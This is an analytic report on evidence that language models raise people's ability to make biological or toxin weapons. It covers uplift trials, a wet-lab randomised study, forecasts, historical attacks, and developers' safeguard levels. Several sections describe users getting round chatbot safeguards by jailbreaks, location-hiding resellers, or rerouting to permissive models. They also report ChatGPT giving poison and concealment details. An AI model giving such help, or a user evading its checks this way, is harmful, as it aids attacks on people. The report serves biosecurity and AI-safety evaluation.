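| OpenAI, students | 25 people with, 25 without | On | Up to 5 hours | +3% |
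| Anthropic, Sonnet 4 | 8–10 people per group | Removed | Up to 2 days | +17% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | 8–10 people per group | Removed | Up to 2 days | +38% |
| Gupta and colleagues, new biological plans | 49 people with, 90 without | Not clear | 6 hours | Did not meet the rule |

Better models are an obvious explanation for the larger gains in 2025. RAND and OpenAI both used models from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. Anthropic's three ratios rose with each more capable model while the task stayed the same. But Amazon's trial came a year later and found no material uplift in biology, so later trials do not always find larger effects. Amazon's model is unnamed, so it is unclear whether it was weaker than Opus 4 at biology.

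The trials also differed in their safeguards. The largest gains, for Anthropic's participants and OpenAI's experts, came from models that did not refuse. These gains estimate $P_U - P_I$, what a person gains from a model without safeguards. RAND's teams and OpenAI's students had to get round refusals, so their results come closer to $P_J - P_I$, what a person gains by jailbreaking a chatbot. Those results were close to zero, but the models dated from 2023, and some of RAND's teams never managed to jailbreak theirs reliably. None of these trials gave similar people the same recent model with and without its safeguards, which would show how much of Opus 4's gain a person could still get by jailbreaking it.

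More time helps the control group catch up. If a person needs 20 hours to find and understand something with a search engine and five hours with a model, a six-hour trial would show a large advantage for the model, and an 80-hour trial might show none. This may partly explain why RAND found no uplift and why Zhang and colleagues' novices gained so much on questions with a 90-minute limit. A determined attacker has weeks, which makes RAND's schedule the more realistic one. But time cannot be the whole explanation, because Amazon's participants had only six hours and their biological plans still did not meet the rule, and OpenAI's participants worked no faster with GPT-4.

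Differences in scoring probably explain much of the contrast between RAND's and Anthropic's results. Anthropic's graders gave credit for individual steps, and all the plans they marked had critical failures. RAND's experts judged whole plans and found none of them satisfactory. If a model helps someone get six of a plan's ten essential steps right instead of three, the score for steps will double. An expert who asks whether the whole plan would work will give both versions a low score, because both would fail. A higher score for steps may be an early sign of danger, since someone with six right steps has fewer left to find, but the plan is not yet more likely to succeed.

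The RAND and OpenAI trials were too small to settle the matter, since either could easily have missed a modest effect. With 25 people in each group, OpenAI's trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, and its correction for multiple comparisons raised that threshold. For Amazon's new biological plans, the threshold was about half a standard deviation. Small samples less easily explain the large gain Anthropic found for Opus 4, though small trials that find an effect tend to overstate it. Grading Amazon's plans with Anthropic's marking scheme would show how much of the difference between the two companies' results comes from the scoring, but Anthropic has not published the scheme.

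## Trials in a working laboratory

Experts who grade a written plan have to guess whether its author could do the laboratory work. Three groups of researchers have instead given novices harmless laboratory tasks and recorded how far they got with and without a language model. The largest of these studies is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Shen Zhou Hong, Alex Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026. Most of the team works at Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology.

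### How the Active Site trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in and around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to work with only the internet and 77 to work with the internet and language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person could attend up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

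Five tasks together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants began by learning to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The three "core" tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring a quantity of RNA. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

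Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, learn to use the equipment, and pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The internet group could read forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email, messaging and AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same internet access and could also use any model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended.

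The models ran without safety classifiers. Any remaining trained refusals probably had little effect, because the tasks were harmless. The trial therefore comes close to measuring $P_U - P_I$, which is roughly the most a jailbreak could add.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the trial ended, but before they learned who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the study, provided part of the money. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

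### Results

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five did so with only the internet, and four did so with models. The ratio in the table is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
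| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

People with access to models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The cell-growing task came closest, with P = 0.059 on a one-sided test, which checks only whether models helped. A two-sided test, which also checks whether they made performance worse, would give a value of about 0.1.

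Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in growing cells was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and was significant on the one-sided test. But dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less alike, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. Models did seem to save time on this task. People who had them succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four.

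The group with models led on most tasks but trailed on the main measure. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine in the internet group, but only four of those fourteen also assembled the DNA, compared with five of the nine. With so few people, the difference on the main measure could easily be due to chance.

### Asking for the right materials

The start of the DNA task is the part of the trial most like asking a chatbot for a list of ingredients. Participants had to work out which pieces of DNA and which reagents they needed, then request them. People with models made their first request sooner than people with only the internet, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The likely reason, judging from the chat logs, is that the models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices had little basis for noticing the errors.

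Slightly more people with models eventually submitted a correct request, since their group was ahead at every recorded step of this task except the last. But they mainly gained speed, and a quick list is of limited use if it is wrong. In the trial, a mistaken request mattered little because people could submit another. Someone buying materials for an attack could lose money and weeks of work through such a mistake, and a strange order might make a supplier suspicious.

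Choosing materials for a particular job takes reasoning as well as recall. In the trial it meant analysing DNA sequences, which the models of 2025 did badly. This complicates the earlier suggestion that a model is likely to get a list of materials right because such a list is mostly recall. A chatbot can produce a list that looks complete and would pass as a successful jailbreak, even though the items don't work together.

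Hong and colleagues report these timings for only one task, and participants chose from an inventory that was guaranteed to include the right items. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. It therefore tested whether people knew what to ask for, but not whether they could have obtained it despite legal controls or a supplier's checks.

### What participants found useful

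In the exit survey, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work may convey some skills better than text does, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy. This supports the argument about tacit knowledge, but also shows that some of that knowledge is already free online in videos. The ranking may slightly understate how helpful people found the models, because those who liked them had several to choose from and may have split their votes.

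People with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet their belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the decline probably wasn't a reaction to hard tasks alone.

About 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to one, although a photograph could have helped with a failed experiment. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could not export files from Claude and left it out of the count. Participants who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Heavier use of the models in general did not predict success at growing cells either, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit.

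### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. With 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But only four people in the model group and five in the internet group finished, which is very little information for comparing the groups. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

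The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Doubling the odds at the internet group's success rate gives

$$\frac{0.066}{0.934} \times 2 \approx 0.14 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.14}{1 + 0.14} \approx 0.12$$

If models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, nearly two out of three trials like this one would have missed the increase. The confidence interval is wide enough to include both models cutting the success rate by three-quarters and models multiplying it by 2.6.

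Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimate that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval. (Its upper end matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.) On this analysis, there is about an 85% chance that language models help at least somewhat.

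This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been if more participants had finished, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few had succeeded. Three other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar overall estimates, which is some evidence that the figure doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice.

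Gains of this size also can't be assumed to multiply across tasks. The estimated gain for the whole core sequence, from the same statistical model, is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Three independent gains of 1.42 would multiply to 2.9, as in the invented example where modest help at several stages added up to a lot. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that the same people tend to succeed at every task. Someone who could finish the hardest task would probably have managed the easier ones without help.

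Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got before stopping. The people with models were ahead at 21 of 22 steps, though Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. An attacker isn't limited to eight weeks, so someone who had got further by then might go on to finish. They might also stay stuck at the last step, as many people did in the DNA task.

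### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 12% success rate with only the internet and 27% with models. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

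The trial is stronger evidence against this prediction than against a small effect. Its 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the group with models. The forecasters had expected 15 points, which is well outside the interval. As a ratio, however, their forecast was 2.25, which the trial can't exclude.

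Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, even though they knew the work best. They expected almost a third of novices to succeed unaided. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small, but the gap may mean that specialists are poor judges of how hard a procedure is for a beginner.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and answered again. They estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. Forecasters evidently see laboratory skill as one part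 of the risk, since a fivefold gain in it would raise their estimate less than fivefold.

The forecasters did not expect such a gain soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They had just watched models do worse than they expected, and may have overcorrected.

### Two smaller studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a December 2025 study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a procedure that takes about three days. Five could use ChatGPT, running the o1 model, as well as the internet. Each participant could make two attempts.

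| Result | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Tests confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with ChatGPT was ahead each time, but only by one or two people. If the model made no difference, chance would still put its users at least two people ahead on the first attempt about a quarter of the time, and at least one ahead in confirmed results half of the time. With five people per group, the gap must be at least four people to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes with the wording of a prompt, so the results don't show how many would have finished without that help.

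The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers also found it distracting and switched to text. The o1 model seemed to fix the button error, but some people felt its long answers slowed them down. A question-and-answer test would not reveal these problems because it doesn't involve operating equipment.

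Anthropic ran an even smaller study in 2024, in which eight people attempted some basic procedures. It reported no evidence that people with Claude did better, but said that everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think.

Eight people are enough to show that some novices can do basic laboratory work from online instructions, but far too few to measure a success rate, let alone a difference between groups. If all eight had passed a task, the true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 63% to 100%. The Active Site trial has since tested tacit knowledge more fully, with mixed results. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow human cells, a skill biologists traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than nine in ten failed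 to complete the core sequence.

These studies also show how hard it is to choose a task of the right difficulty. Romero-Severson and colleagues found their task too easy, because most of the control group could do it with some help, which left little room for a model to make a difference. Active Site's core sequence was so difficult that almost no one in either group finished it.

### Whether novices are the right people to study

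All three studies recruited novices, and some critics think they are the wrong people to worry about. They argue that a novice faces so many obstacles that removing one changes little, while someone with a few years of training may lack only one piece of knowledge, which a chatbot could supply. If so, trained people would become dangerous with a model's help long before novices did, and a company that waited for novices to succeed in a trial would learn of the danger too late.

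One argument for focusing on novices is that they far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose there are 1,000 novices for every trained biologist, and both are equally likely to attempt an attack. For biologists to add as much risk as novices, a model would have to raise a biologist's chance of success by 1,000 times as many percentage points. That is possible if a novice's chance is practically nil. Suppose a model doubles both chances, from one in 100 million to two in 100 million for novices and from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 for biologists. The biologists' gain is then 100,000 times larger, and they account for nearly all of the added risk. Which group matters more therefore depends on how close to zero a novice's chance starts, as well as on the size of each group. The Active Site trial made that starting chance look much higher than it is, because it provided a laboratory and all the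 materials.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, raises the related objection that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices from the same model, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues give much the same explanation for why their participants gained so little. In the DNA task, for example, a trained biologist might have spotted the wrong sequences before requesting anything.

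Trained people may gain less from a model than novices do, because they need less help and may already know what it would tell them. In the Active Site trial, models helped people with more experience slightly less with growing cells, although the estimate is very uncertain and few participants had much experience. In OpenAI's 2024 planning trial, biologists gained more than students, but only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests. A laboratory trial with trained people would be the obvious way to find out whether they gain more or less.

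Such a trial is harder to run. A researcher who co-wrote the Active Site study, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems' abilities, notes that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners, so two small groups may be badly matched. A crossover design would reduce that problem by comparing each expert with themselves.

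### Whether the models are too old

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. It looks as if better models could remove some of the obstacles the trial found. The wrong DNA sequences were errors of analysis, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents, models that can use software and carry out a series of steps, have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools built for biologists make fewer such errors.

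OpenAI's o3 had already outscored most virologists on a written test, and models of its generation had multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, but people who had access to those models in a laboratory did hardly better than people who didn't. Higher test scores in 2026 are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that newer models would help people succeed more often in the laboratory. The evidence would be stronger if the newer models had improved most at the tasks that stopped people in 2025, such as choosing materials, and weaker if people mainly lacked hands-on practice.

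People may also get better at using the models they already have. The METR article points out that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that outside developers can take months to build useful tools around a new model. Four hours of training may not have been enough, and an attacker could spend much longer learning. But the ban on asking other people for help may have made the models look more useful than they are, since someone outside a trial could post a question on a forum.

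The September review still cites the Active Site trial for its randomised evidence on laboratory work, although the models tested in the trial were by then more than a year old. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it ran. No developer could do this before every release, so METR's author proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, with several models in each. The results would come too late to stop a release, but a developer could tighten the safeguards on any model that isn't open-weight.

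## Real attempts before and since chatbots

Records of real attempts, unlike experiments, can show whether anyone has used a chatbot to attempt an attack. Attempted biological attacks were rare before language models existed. In *Bioterrorism* (2022), Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone searched the Global Terrorism Database, which the University of Maryland maintains, and found 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. The attacks killed nine people and injured 806, and made up about 0.02% of all attacks in the database.

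Most of the injuries came from one case in 1984, when members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with a common bacterium. They made 751 people ill, but nobody died. The commune ran its own medical laboratory, so it already had equipment and people who could use it.

The database includes an event only if someone other than a state deliberately used violence or made an immediate threat of it. The event must also meet at least two of three conditions: the attacker had a political, economic, religious or social aim; the attacker wanted to intimidate or send a message to a wider audience; the attack fell outside the bounds of lawful warfare. The database therefore includes failed attacks, but excludes private poisonings with no wider aim and plots that the police stopped before anyone tried to carry them out.

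The count of 33 attacks therefore leaves out some people who tried to get a biological weapon. In December 2014, for example, the FBI arrested a man in Manhattan and accused him of trying to buy ricin, a highly lethal toxin, on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. The US Department of Justice (2015) said law enforcement had intercepted him, so there was no attack to include in the count.

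Other people had obtained ricin before there were chatbots to consult. A chronology from KION, a Californian television station, lists letters containing it in 2003 and a small amount in a Las Vegas hotel room in 2008, whose occupant had gone to hospital with breathing problems. In 2018, prosecutors charged a Navy veteran over letters to President Trump and other leaders. The FBI said the letters tested positive for ricin, but the authorities intercepted them and nobody was hurt, according to ABC News' *Man charged after toxic letters sent to Trump, other leaders*. None of these people came close to a mass-casualty attack, and The Indian Express' *From invisible life to national probe* notes that there is no recorded case of anyone causing one with ricin.

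### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had thousands of followers, plenty of money and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it repeatedly released what it believed to be dangerous bacteria or toxins, but as far as anyone knows these releases killed nobody. Later tests showed that its anthrax bacteria were a harmless strain. The sect had much more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least 13 people.

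Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned members of the sect for their study *Aum Shinrikyo*. They found that the sect had difficulty both producing and spreading its agents. Its strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund a weapons programme, but also distorted how members developed the weapons and judged their progress. Better information might have exposed some of the mistakes, but it would have done less to correct leaders who misjudged how the work was going.

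In 2001, someone far better prepared mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011, a committee of the US National Research Council found that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

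If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker had years of experience with the organism, a dangerous strain of it and a proper laboratory. A chatbot could have told him little that he needed. Aum Shinrikyo had money and educated people but lacked that experience, which fits the argument that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier. The two cases can't be used to separate the effect of skill from that of access, though, because Ivins had both. They also don't show how much a chatbot would help somebody in between, such as a trained biologist who has a laboratory but has never worked with a dangerous pathogen.

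### What ChatGPT's users asked

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, companies that run chatbots have been able to see what some people ask about weapons. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). The South Korean newspaper Herald Business reports that others were about spreading a pathogen through the air or altering a virus to resist a vaccine.

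The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users received step-by-step guides that, according to employees, even high-school biology students could follow. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told the Journal that the specialists had judged some answers dangerously accurate, but press accounts don't give the proportion of answers that were accurate. The number of users is also a poor measure of the danger of mass casualties, since an accurate answer about a poison for one victim is very different from one about a contagious virus.

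The same accounts don't report that these users needed a jailbreak. Herald Business describes someone persuading ChatGPT to give an answer it had first refused, but that answer concerned an incendiary weapon, not a biological one. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's employees kept finding problematic responses after the release of GPT-5 in summer 2025. Some users may therefore have got answers by asking directly, because ChatGPT didn't always refuse, in which case the safeguards withheld little or nothing from them.

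None of these users is also reported to have acted on what they learned. *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian account of the investigation, reports that the Journal couldn't tell whether people were really seeking weapons or only testing the chatbot's limits. One user received a detailed explanation of how to make ricin, then spoke of killing their parents.

OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't tell the police. The company says it alerts law enforcement when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. US law generally leaves that decision to the company. In May 2026, Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats, according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske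 våpen* (2026).

This makes the lack of known attacks less reassuring. A banned user may give up, open another account or switch to a different chatbot, and people also ask Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions. Unless somebody investigates, nobody knows what the user did next. Closing the account of the user who spoke of killing their parents doesn't show whether they were joking or serious.

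### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, which protects them but prevents outsiders from checking its account.

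| Research | What Claude helped with | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how a mosquito-borne virus spreads and evades immunity | Code for a platform used by researchers; later, editing of research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing | Confined the user to weaker models |
| Immune evasion in the family of viruses that includes smallpox | A complete grant application | Did not block it |
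| Venom molecules as possible painkillers and other drugs | A catalogue of molecules and a system for designing new ones | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins, mainly for therapeutic use | Computational research and progress reports | Let most of the work through |

These scientists mostly got round the safeguards without jailbreaks like those Cisco and Mindgard demonstrated. They connected from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, using resellers or American servers to hide their location. In the first case, a safety classifier blocked the requests, and the platform's developer routed similar ones to competitors' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer was back within days.

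The safeguards affected how much help people received. The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with models that Anthropic protects less strictly because they are less capable. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, well below what a stronger model could have provided. The research plan was still in its early phases, although Anthropic thought the group probably had physical samples of the virus.

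Claude Opus 5 contributed more in the third case. In about an hour, it drafted an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and plans for what to do if the experiments failed. The classifier allowed this because the proposal's stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The draft saved a lot of time, but the application described access to a high-containment laboratory, and scientists who work in one can usually write a proposal themselves. The idea would also still need to be tested in the laboratory.

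Anthropic designed its classifier mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The last two cases fell outside that aim because they involved new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably identify a technical user's intent, and that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, since it would run those programmes itself, but the two uses are hard to separate.

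The five cases were also selected for being notable. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The disclosure is good evidence that capable scientists want these models enough to hide where they are. It provides little evidence about whether a chatbot can turn a novice into an attacker, because nobody in the five cases was a novice or had asked for the ingredients of a weapon.

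### Criminal cases

Few public court cases involve both a chatbot and a biological toxin. The closest is from North Carolina, where police announced in October 2025 that they had arrested a woman for attempted murder, alleging that she had put prescription drugs in her husband's drink. According to The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*, an officer's affidavit stated that she had used ChatGPT to research lethal drug combinations and the effects of three poisons, including ricin.

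In April 2026, prosecutors dropped charges against a woman accused of using ChatGPT to try to poison her husband, citing insufficient evidence. Her husband later sued OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that screenshots in his complaint show the chatbot telling her how much of a poisonous plant could be fatal and how someone might hide it. The complaint says she gave an innocent reason for asking. OpenAI said it had banned her and given information to the police.

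These are allegations in a lawsuit, and no criminal court convicted her. If they are accurate, ChatGPT gave her facts about a poison and answered follow-up questions about concealment. The facts would be in a toxicology reference, so anything ChatGPT added probably came from matching them to her questions. The arrest warrant concerned prescription drugs, not the plant or ricin, and the affidavit doesn't establish that ChatGPT told her how to make a biological toxin.

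In an Ohio case, a man sent officials threatening letters, nearly 50 of which contained white powder that he passed off as poison and sometimes called ricin, according to The Washington Times (2026). He also used ChatGPT, but the questions that Townhall, an American news site, mentions were about the charges and prison sentence he might face. The record doesn't support counting this as a chatbot-assisted biological threat.

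A more serious alleged plot apparently didn't involve a chatbot. India's National Investigation Agency accuses a doctor in Hyderabad of turning his home into a laboratory to prepare ricin for Islamic State. The agency says handlers abroad guided him, according to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*. If so, he got from people the kind of direction that many fear a chatbot might provide. The doctor's lawyer told The Indian Express that someone had lured his client into what he believed was a business, that nobody had told him to extract ricin, and that he had none when police arrested him.

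No one has shown that, in any of these cases, a chatbot gave instructions for a biological toxin or pathogen that a person then made or used.

### What such records can't show

People are easiest to find when they ask openly on a service that keeps its conversations. The platform in Anthropic's first case used a service that retained no data, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with the model's developer. AP's *What to know about how a suspect in the killing* (2026) explains that police can obtain chatbot records much as they obtain texts and emails. They usually do so after they have a suspect. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that a user isn't very sophisticated. The most capable attackers may therefore be the least likely to appear in any count.

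It would also be a mistake to treat everyone who asks as a potential attacker. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot, and ten of them ask about a poison because they intend to use it. If one in 100,000 of the others asks the same thing out of curiosity, for a novel or to test the safeguards, that adds about 1,000 harmless people. A company that reported everyone who asked would then report about 100 harmless people to the police for every real plotter. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real proportion.

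Many people now ask a chatbot what they would once have typed into a search engine. That may account for some of the increase in questions, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that more people are plotting attacks.

Even when intent is clear, a chat log doesn't show whether searching would have helped as much. Pearl cites a New York Times report that members of the jihadist group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for an attack, then practised until they could use them successfully. He suggests that a reputable book would probably have helped them as much. An investigator could reduce this doubt by comparing the log with the suspect's earlier searches. If someone had searched for weeks and failed to solve a problem, then solved it after one reply, the chatbot probably made a difference.

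No biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help has come to public attention. That is weak evidence of safety, because such attacks were rare to begin with. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $t$ years is

$$P(\text{no attacks}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

ChatGPT has been available for nearly four years. Over four years, the chance of no attacks falls to 5% only when the average rate $\lambda$ reaches about 0.75 attacks per year, since $e^{-0.75 \times 4} \approx 0.05$. Four years without an attack is therefore compatible with any average rate up to about three attacks every four years. The models that cause the most concern, those released since summer 2025, have been available for little more than a year at most. For a single year, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about three attacks.

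Rarer and more destructive events are harder still to learn about in this way. Righetti put the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic at 0.15% without his hypothetical AI system and 1.0% with it. The chance of four years without such an epidemic is then

$$0.9985^4 \approx 99.4\% \quad\text{or}\quad 0.99^4 \approx 96.1\%$$

A quiet four years is almost equally likely in both cases, although the yearly risk is nearly seven times higher in one of them.

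Smaller attacks are more frequent, but still too rare for a change in their rate to show up quickly. At the historical rate of 33 in 50 years, a four-year period would have two or three on average. It would need at least seven for the increase to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If chatbots had doubled the underlying rate, only about 28% of four-year periods would have that many, so the increase would usually go undetected.

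## What developers and forecasters conclude

A rise in attacks could take many years to show up, and companies that release a new model every few months can't wait for it. The leading developers instead decide in advance how much dangerous ability a model may have before it needs stronger safeguards. To judge whether a model has reached that level, they run question tests and planning trials before release and have specialists try to get harmful help from it. They report the decision in the model's system card.

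### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic first applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Its policy sets levels of dangerous ability called capability thresholds. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a mass-casualty weapon. The policy requires Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

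Before Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had released every model under AI Safety Level 2, its baseline, which requires training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its parameters from opportunistic thieves. Level 3 is designed to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. In the company's bioweapon planning trial, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, a little under Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed Level 3, but applied it anyway. It released Claude Sonnet 4 under Level 2.

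Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures meant to make models harder to steal and harder to use for catastrophic harm. The company aimed the new filters at extended help with making a weapon, more than at single facts that anyone can look up. The protections would still largely serve their purpose if a chatbot revealed one well-known material, but a jailbreak that worked on every question in a long project would defeat them.

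OpenAI defines two capability levels for biology. A model at the High level could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" in creating biological or chemical threats, as quoted by BGR. A model at the next level, Critical, could help experts develop highly dangerous new threats or carry out the whole process without human involvement.

In June 2025, OpenAI still rated o3, one of its most advanced models, below High. A month later it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as High, although the two scored similarly on its tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI called the decision precautionary and said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High too.

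### "Cannot rule out" and "has shown"

Fortune (2025) presented the High rating as a finding, writing that it "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. OpenAI had applied the rating as a precaution, saying only that it wasn't confident enough that the model couldn't provide such assistance.

A company can sensibly add safeguards long before it has proof. Let $p$ be the probability that a model would really help a novice, $B$ the harm that safeguards would prevent if so, and $C$ the cost of the safeguards, including the help that legitimate users lose. Safeguards are worth having when

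$$pB > C \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C}{B}$$

If the harm prevented were 20 times the cost (an invented figure), any chance above 5% would justify them. Someone who knew only that the company had acted on this rule could conclude that it put the chance above 5%, but not that it thought the danger was more likely than not.

What a company can rule out also depends on its tests. A poor score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a test that models nearly always pass can't rule anything out. A developer may therefore write "cannot rule out" either because its model has become more dangerous or because its tests have become too easy.

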